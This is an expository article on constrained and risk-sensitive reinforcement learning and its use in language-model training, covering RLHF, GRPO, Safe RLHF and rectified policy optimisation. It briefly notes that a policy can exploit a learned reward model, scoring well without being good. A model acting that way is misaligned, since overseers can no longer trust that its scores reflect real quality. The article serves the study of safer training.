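# Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning, and its use in training language models and agents

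## Average reward, rare disasters and how language models are trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of the early work concerned games, robots and industrial control. It is now also a regular stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example.

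Nearly all of this training maximises average reward. The average can be high even if one outcome in a thousand is catastrophic, and risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning deal with such outcomes explicitly. Researchers developed these methods largely for machines that can crash or injure people. Whether they have any influence on how language models are trained is less settled.

### The standard objective

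The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, an action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be one point per parcel delivered.

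The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in it is the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so one policy produces many different returns. The standard objective is the mean return, J(π) = E[R], and the best policy is the one with the highest J. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this the risk-neutral criterion because J doesn't depend on the variance or anything else about the shape of the return distribution.

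An agent usually cannot calculate J, so it has to estimate from experience how to raise it. Policy-gradient methods, which language-model training draws on, run the current policy, record the return of each episode, and change the probability of the actions taken in proportion to that return. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the whole family from J. The simplest member, REINFORCE (1992), multiplies the return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions. That product, averaged over many episodes, equals the gradient of J. Later versions first subtract a baseline from the return, roughly what the policy normally achieves from the same state. The difference is called the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative one become less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes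 the estimate less noisy without changing the objective.

Suppose now that policy A always returns 10. Policy B returns 11.2 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001. The mean for B is

0.999 × 11.2 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 11.1888 − 1 ≈ 10.19,

so an agent that maximises expected return picks B. It gains 0.19 points per episode on average and accepts a loss of 1,000 about once in a thousand episodes. The puzzle is an old one. García and Fernández reproduce an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, in which one policy has a mean return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another earns 310 every time (leaving out a small term common to both). The standard objective selects the policy that can fall to 44.

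The mean does include the disaster, weighted by its probability. For B, this subtracts one point per episode, which is less than B's gain of about 1.2. Had the disaster been −1,200, A would have had the higher mean. Where losses add up and gains can offset them, as in a firm that makes millions of cheap deliveries, one can fairly argue that the designer only needs to get the size of the penalty right. This argument is much weaker where a single loss ends the enterprise or falls on someone who has no share in the gains. It also requires somebody to state the size of the loss in the same units as the reward. With a disaster probability of 0.001, B has the higher mean only if the loss is smaller than about 1,189, and few designers could justify valuing a broken arm in parcels that precisely.

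### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who wants to prevent B's disaster can ask what the agent should optimise, what it may do while learning, and which actions a separate mechanism should block when the agent tries to take them. Four groups of methods address these questions.

Constrained Markov decision processes and conditional value-at-risk both change what the agent optimises. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on expected cost, where cost is a signal for harm that the designer keeps separate from reward. Conditional value-at-risk replaces the mean over all outcomes with the mean over the worst few. Safe exploration aims to limit harm during learning, when the agent tries actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Shielding adds a component outside the policy that, as the agent acts, blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule.

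Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An agent may finish training with a policy as cautious as A but hit the −1,000 dozens of times along the way. A shield may stop a policy like B from taking the fatal action without changing the policy, so removing the shield brings the danger back. The questions do overlap somewhat. García and Fernández sort the field into methods that change the optimisation criterion and methods that change exploration, but point out that a new criterion also alters how the agent explores.

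The form of the safety requirement also matters. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on expected total cost from limits that must hold at every step. Its examples of the stricter kind include the maximum torque on a robot's joints, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded once, and the minimum distance between a self-driving car and the nearest obstacle. These stricter limits are hard to meet through learning alone, so engineers often add an external safety filter to enforce them.

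### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to a language model, with one step for each token (a word or part of a word). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment adds no randomness, because the new state is the old text with the token appended. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward comes only then, for the response as a whole. The policy π is the model itself, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

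J averages over prompts as well as responses, so a disaster can be rare in two ways. The model may give a dangerous answer to an ordinary prompt once in a thousand samples, or it may give one nearly every time to an unusual prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies a reward where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. It begins with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, and it then goes through these steps:

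1. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. Many such comparisons make up the preference data.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators choose response 1 over response 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three points to winning 95%.
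3. The language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

In this procedure, the scale of the reward model's scores comes from how consistently annotators prefer one response to another, not from how much worse the rejected response is. Nobody assigns a disaster a reward of −1,000, so a clumsy answer and a dangerous answer can end up with similar scores if annotators all reject both.

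The policy update in step 3 also contains a penalty for straying from the starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the update phase. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the model now gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets its price. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the standard reason for the penalty: it reduces over-optimisation of the reward model. A learned score only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from its origin will find responses that score well without being good.

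Some implementations adjust β during training. In Chaudhary and colleagues' version, β rises when the divergence exceeds a target and falls when the divergence is below it. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty for harm in much the same way, so RLHF already has a way to hold a quantity near a limit. However, that quantity is distance from the starting model, and harmful behavior can occur at small or large distances.

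The penalty also does little to prevent rare disasters. Suppose that the starting model gives a certain terrible answer once in a million samples and the trained model gives it once in a thousand, while the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same. The divergence rises by about 0.006. With the coefficient of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, this lowers the objective by roughly 0.0002, which almost any gain in average score would outweigh.

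### Automatically checked answers and GRPO

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so no reward model is needed. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the learned score with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The training set contained about 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Lowering β let the model drift further, and its average score on a wider set of tests then usually fell.

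The checker measures only correctness. In the 8-billion-parameter version, this stage raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the safety average fell from 89.0 to 88.3. These declines are small, but the reward had no term to discourage them. An average over six tests would also barely reflect a one-in-a-thousand failure.

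*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents (models that use tools over many steps). *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains that, for agents, the reward scores a whole trajectory of alternating model actions and environment responses, and arrives only at the end, possibly after dozens of exchanges. With this kind of reward, a destructive command halfway through is penalized only if it lowers the final score.

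Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO removes the extra network, about as large as the policy, that PPO normally needs to estimate the baseline. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model or a checker scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result as the advantage of every token in that answer. Answers that score above the mean become more likely, and those below it less likely. As in PPO, a clipping rule keeps each update small. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward.

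All of these procedures optimise an average by default. Shen and colleagues place REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and the training of agents under the single objective J = E[R], and distinguish them by how they sample trajectories and assign rewards. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe standard RLHF as risk-neutral. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a reward model, falls outside Shen and colleagues' scheme, but it also minimises a loss averaged over its examples. A developer can penalise harmful answers in the reward, but the algorithm then maximises the average of the new total, so good answers can still offset terrible ones.

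Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed REINFORCE and GRPO in the case where every answer is either right or wrong. Plain REINFORCE maximises p, the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. GRPO maximises the average of a rescaled p, close to arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. In the idealised version, a small improvement on a question that the model already answers correctly 99.9% of the time counts about 16 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. GRPO thus gives some extra weight to rare failures, provided that the sampled groups contain any. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer this scaling to plain p.

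The extra weight depends on how often failures happen, and GRPO largely ignores how bad they are. Take a group of 64 answers from a model that behaves like policy B, with 63 scores of 11.2 and one of −1,000. After normalisation, the disaster has an advantage of about −7.9 and each of the other answers about +0.13. If the disaster scores −1,000,000 instead, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation grows with the loss. By contrast, this change would lower B's expected return from 10.19 to about −989, and an agent that maximised expected return would switch to A.

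### Grades of carry-over

Methods against rare harm could enter this training through the objective, the choice of samples, the training environment or a filter around the finished model. Words such as "safe", "constrained" and "risk-averse" travel more easily than the methods behind them, so it helps to grade carry-over, the uptake of a method in language-model training, by the evidence for it:

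1. Borrowed vocabulary: a paper or company document uses the method's terms without its mathematics or its mechanism.
2. Borrowed formulation: the work states the language-model problem in the method's own form, for instance with a separate cost and a numerical limit on it.
3. Published experiments: researchers have trained small or open models with the method and reported the results.
4. Documented use in deployment: a developer states that it used the method to train a model that it then released to users.

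Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J with a conditional value-at-risk objective, so their work reaches the third grade. The fourth grade depends on what developers publish. A company may use a method without mentioning it, so the grade is based only on public evidence.

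## Constrained Markov decision processes: a limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the environment returns a cost c(s, a) at every step as well as a reward r(s, a). The cost might be 1 if a robot touches a person and 0 otherwise, and there can be several costs, each with its own limit. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return,

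J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the limit d. A feasible policy is one that respects every limit. Among feasible policies only the reward matters, so an agent gains nothing by pushing its cost further below d. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment, and most later work starts from its definition.

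Policies A and B from the previous section have mean returns of 10 and 10.1888. If B's one-in-a-thousand disaster also carries a cost of 1 and the rewards stay the same, then J_C(A) = 0 and J_C(B) = 0.001. A limit of d = 0.0005, which allows one disaster in 2,000 episodes on average, rules out B but not A. However, an agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and B has an expected cost of exactly 0.0005 and an expected return of 10.0944. This is the best feasible policy, because playing B more often would break the limit and playing it less often would lower the expected return.

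### The finite case as a linear programme

If the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities known, a computer can find the best policy without any trial and error. The method describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. This is its occupancy measure:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values of x sum to 1. The expected return is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by (1 − γ), and the expected cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in x, although they generally depend nonlinearly on π.

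It remains to exclude visit frequencies that no policy could produce. Kushwaha and colleagues write this condition as a balance of flows. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The left side measures how often the agent is in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. Together with x ≥ 0 and the cost limit, these equations form a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's probability of action a in that state. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to countably many states, where the programme has infinitely many variables and finite approximations have to stand in for it.

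The linear programme also explains why the best policy may need a coin toss. It has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting x ≥ 0. Without a cost limit there is one constraint per state, which leaves room for one action in each state, so the best policy need not randomise. Each cost limit adds a constraint and so allows one more non-zero variable, which means the policy may choose between two actions in one more state. A single cost limit is enough to require randomisation, as A and B show, although Kushwaha and colleagues mention it in connection with several constraints. Altman's book gives the number of randomisations needed for both discounted and average costs.

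### The Lagrangian method

Most problems of practical interest are too large for a linear programme, and the transition probabilities are unknown. The usual approach is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is simply the best policy for the reward r − λc, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can look for it. The method alternates between the policy and the price:

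1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Update the policy to increase its expected total of r − λc.
3. Estimate J_C from the batch and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size. The price rises if the cost exceeds the limit and falls if there is slack.
4. Repeat with the new policy and the new price.

For the two example policies, L is 10 + 0.0005λ under A and 10.1888 − 0.0005λ under B, and the two are equal at λ = 188.8. A disaster already loses 1,000 points of reward, so at this λ its total penalty is 1,188.8, the break-even loss from the previous section. The designer can therefore get the penalty from the multiplier instead of guessing it.

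When λ is 188.8, however, A, B and every mixture of the two score the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. It prefers B when λ is 188 and A when λ is 189. An agent that always plays the higher-scoring option will therefore alternate. While it plays B, the cost is above the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes 188.8, the agent switches to A, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls until the agent returns to B. Over a long run it spends about half its time on each, so its average behavior over training is the right mixture, but a developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets either A or B. Rare costs add noise to this cycle. A batch of 1,000 episodes of B contains no disaster about 37% of the time, and λ then falls even though B's true cost is twice the limit.

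### The zero duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of L is at least the best feasible return, because a feasible policy's L is never lower than its return. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the best feasible return. For A and B, the bound falls from 10.1888 at λ = 0 to 10.0944 at λ = 188.8, then rises. The coin-tossing policy achieves 10.0944, so the gap is zero. If the agent could use only A or only B, the best feasible return would be 10, leaving a gap of 0.0944.

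Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, although the problem is not convex in the policy. The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. So for any two policies, there is a third whose return and costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and a classical theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

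With neural networks the gap is small instead of zero. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), and the constant grows with the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues note that commonly used networks often don't satisfy this assumption, since many output only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. Such a network may be unable to split probability between two very different actions, which a constrained optimum can require.

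They also showed that the Lagrangian method converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, provided each round of policy learning comes close to the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when an exact planner found the best policy for each multiplier. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

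The convergence result applies to the value of the bound and does not guarantee the cost of the last policy. In the A/B example, λ can be exactly right while the agent plays B. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also examines the limits of learning from weighted rewards, and rules out non-convexity as their cause because the gap is zero despite it. The gap is not always zero, however. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with a positive gap, in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

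### Keeping to the limit during training

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation in terms of control engineering. It observes that the usual multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The total keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly, so it reacts late and overshoots. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the delay worse.

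The remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in industry, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_I × (accumulated excess cost) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (rate of change of cost),

with λ kept at zero or above. The proportional term reacts at once and damps the swings. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the PID version dramatically reduced violations.

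*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Among policies within a KL divergence δ of the current one, each CPO update picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the cost limit. This yields a new multiplier each time, so none carries over from one update to the next. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, a recovery step reduces cost and ignores reward.

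The predictions rest on data from the old policy, so they can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old one. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a later benchmark, list this as a worst-case guarantee that Lagrangian TRPO lacks. The bound can be very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_C. If no step costs more than 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.07.

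In the original experiments, with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. With the Lagrangian method, the cost usually settled near the limit eventually but exceeded it earlier in training. In one task the cost stayed near the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

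### A limit or a fixed penalty

If a right penalty weight for the cost exists, a designer could build it into the reward from the start and do without the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues give this idea some theoretical support, noting that varying the weights on different rewards traces the same Pareto front as varying the limits. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose reward cannot rise without a rise in cost.

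Choosing the weight on cost is difficult because it has no simple relation to the cost of the resulting policy. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe area. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

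Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed trade-off does not keep the agent within the limit during training, even if it produces a safe policy at the end. In the A/B example, no fixed penalty makes the agent prefer the coin toss to both A and B. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, the penalty must double to 377.6, while the limit of one disaster in 2,000 episodes does not change.

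These replies are strongest when the designer can name an acceptable rate of harm but can't put a price on it. When the price is known, as it may be for damaged parcels, a penalty is enough. Learned multipliers also need tuning. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks, the agent stayed within the limit but could lose much of its return.

### Safety Gym

Researchers had tested these methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) supplied a common set of simulated environments, which Ray and colleagues described and used for a first comparison. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Obstacles include danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes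 at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter give 18 environments with costs. Nine more have no obstacles and let researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

Every step with an unsafe contact costs 1, however many things the robot touches. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at d = 25 per episode. They ran each algorithm three times per environment and divided the results by those of PPO without a constraint:

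| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the cost limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept more of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicts the earlier CPO experiments, even though Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in harder environments. They also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states, which the original work used to tighten the constraint, and they caution that their hand-tuned results may not show any method at its best. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian versions earned almost no return.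 Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach Doggo to walk, and constrained reinforcement learning could teach simpler robots to avoid obstacles, but no constrained method in the test could teach Doggo to do both.

Ray and colleagues also proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, without endorsing a particular algorithm. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, as engineers do when they identify hazards and keep a system away from them. Their examples of possible applications include question-answering systems that must not mislead people about medical emergencies.

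An objection from AI alignment research is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can be as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Proponents of constrained reinforcement learning reply that human judgements can supply cost functions as well as reward functions, an idea that Safe RLHF later applied to language models. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. The objection still holds to some extent, since a learned cost can be wrong too, but a developer can measure and correct a separate cost without changing the task.

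### A limit of zero

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the benchmark on newer software and added robots, speed limits, camera input and multi-agent tasks. They also released a library of 16 algorithms. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, used this suite to study a limit of zero. They object to positive limits such as 25 when any violation would be catastrophic.

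Existing methods work poorly when the cost limit d is zero. Costs are never negative, so J_C − d is never negative either, and the multiplier can never fall. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent is permanently too cautious. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero. CPO spends much of its time in recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

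At each update, SB-TRPO (safety-biased TRPO) calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, requires only a fixed fraction of it (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In finite problems, an idealised version converges to the best zero-cost policy if a zero-cost policy exists. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows five methods on two of the tasks. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns reward for circling inside a boundary. Point Goal is a navigation task with dense obstacles. "Safe reward" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

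| Method | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Point Goal: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% | 17 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.96 | 91% | −1.8 | 81% | 17 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% | 9.3 |

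On Point Goal, CPO had the fewest unsafe episodes of these five, but its negative reward means it was not doing the task. SB-TRPO made progress towards the goals but still violated the constraint in about a third of episodes. No method came near perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods, and recommend additional safeguards at deployment. They also raised the limit to 15 for the older methods, which on the easier tasks then incurred costs up to the new limit but gained little reward.

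### Many small harms or one catastrophe

A limit on expected cost constrains the average cost per episode but not how that cost is distributed across episodes. A Safety Gym robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone has an expected cost of 25. So does a robot that spends all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 in a danger zone and avoids danger in the rest. A limit of 25 permits both. This is correct if each step does the same small amount of damage, because the two robots are then equally bad. If a long stay destroys the robot, the second is much worse.

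Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) similarly argue in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that a limit on expected total cost cannot replace a limit that must hold at every step, because the expected total averages the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory.

The Point Goal results show this difference in practice. TRPO-Lagrangian and SB-TRPO had almost the same mean cost, 17 and 18, both below the usual limit of 25. Dividing each mean by the share of episodes with a violation gives a rough cost per unsafe episode of 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 56 for SB-TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian was therefore unsafe less often, but its unsafe episodes were worse on average, which the mean cost hardly reflects.

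A designer can avoid part of the problem by giving a catastrophe a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, as in the A/B example. If each episode can contain at most one catastrophe, the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe, and the constraint limits that probability directly. This requires a clear line between catastrophes and lesser harms, and it treats everything beyond the line as equally bad. Where costs vary in size, a lower mean can accompany a worse tail. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that, during training on a car navigation task, the PID Lagrangian method had a lower mean cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method, 13.7 against 16.7. But the cost exceeded in only 1% of episodes was higher with PID, 83 against 64. The paper did not find a significant difference between the two methods overall.

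## Expected-cost limits in language-model fine-tuning

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the constrained Markov decision process to RLHF. Each episode consists of a prompt and a single response. A reward model scores the response for helpfulness, a cost model scores it for harmfulness, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of harmfulness relative to helpfulness. Most later work on cost limits for language models reuses this design, and often its data and scoring models too.

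### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators state one overall preference per pair of responses, so they have to weigh help against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is a complete, well-organized answer, and the other is a refusal that mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, but annotators cannot record both judgments in a single preference.

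In Safe RLHF, annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

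The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, its loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term rewards the model for giving the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, which makes zero the boundary between them. Taken alone, these label terms make a cost of −3 equivalent to a 5% chance that an annotator would call the response harmful, and a cost of +3 to a 95% chance.

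Like an ordinary reward score, a high cost mainly reflects how consistently annotators would object to a response, not how much damage the response would do.

### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first state the goal in a strict form:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model may give.

They then observe that it is not straightforward to guarantee this for all possible responses with reinforcement learning. Taken literally, the condition is out of reach for an ordinary language model, which gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, however small. So they replace it with a limit on the average:

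maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

A limit on average cost can allow rare, severe harm. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, 99 with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +50. The average is (−99 + 50)/100 = −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. A stricter limit does not remove the problem. With a limit of d = −3, the model can still give one response at +50 if the other 99 are at −4, because the average is then −3.46.

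In Safety Gym, costs were never negative, so an expected-cost limit of zero ruled out every violation. A learned cost model gives safe responses negative scores, so when costs are averaged, a very safe answer to one user can offset a dangerous answer to another.

The multiplier sees only the average. After each batch, Safe RLHF sets

λ_new = λ · exp(ηλ(J_C − d)),

where J_C is a moving average of recent costs and η is a step size. The exponential keeps λ positive. The policy is then trained with PPO on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ so that a high price does not make the updates larger. In the first round of training, λ started at 1, η was 0.01 and the limit was zero. At those settings, an average cost of −0.49 lowers λ by about 0.5% per update, so the price of harm falls while the model is still giving the response that costs +50.

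Dai and colleagues want the penalty weight to fall when the average cost is low, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. They started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, they sampled responses, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the prompts that had exposed weaknesses to the prompt set.

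Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When human judges compared the two models directly, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the differences were 245 and 268 points.

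The improvement is large, and it puts Safe RLHF at the third grade of carry-over (published experiments). But 2.45% of responses, about one in 41, were still harmful on prompts that largely target safety problems, and an insult counts the same as a usable weapon recipe in that figure. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model responds.

Safe RLHF also compares its moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than the moving multiplier did. This supports using limits rather than fixed penalties, although several later methods returned to a fixed weight and reported good results.

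### Penalising violations one response at a time

Under an average-cost limit, safe answers can offset dangerous ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer.

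Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0), and maximises

E[R − λC⁺] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

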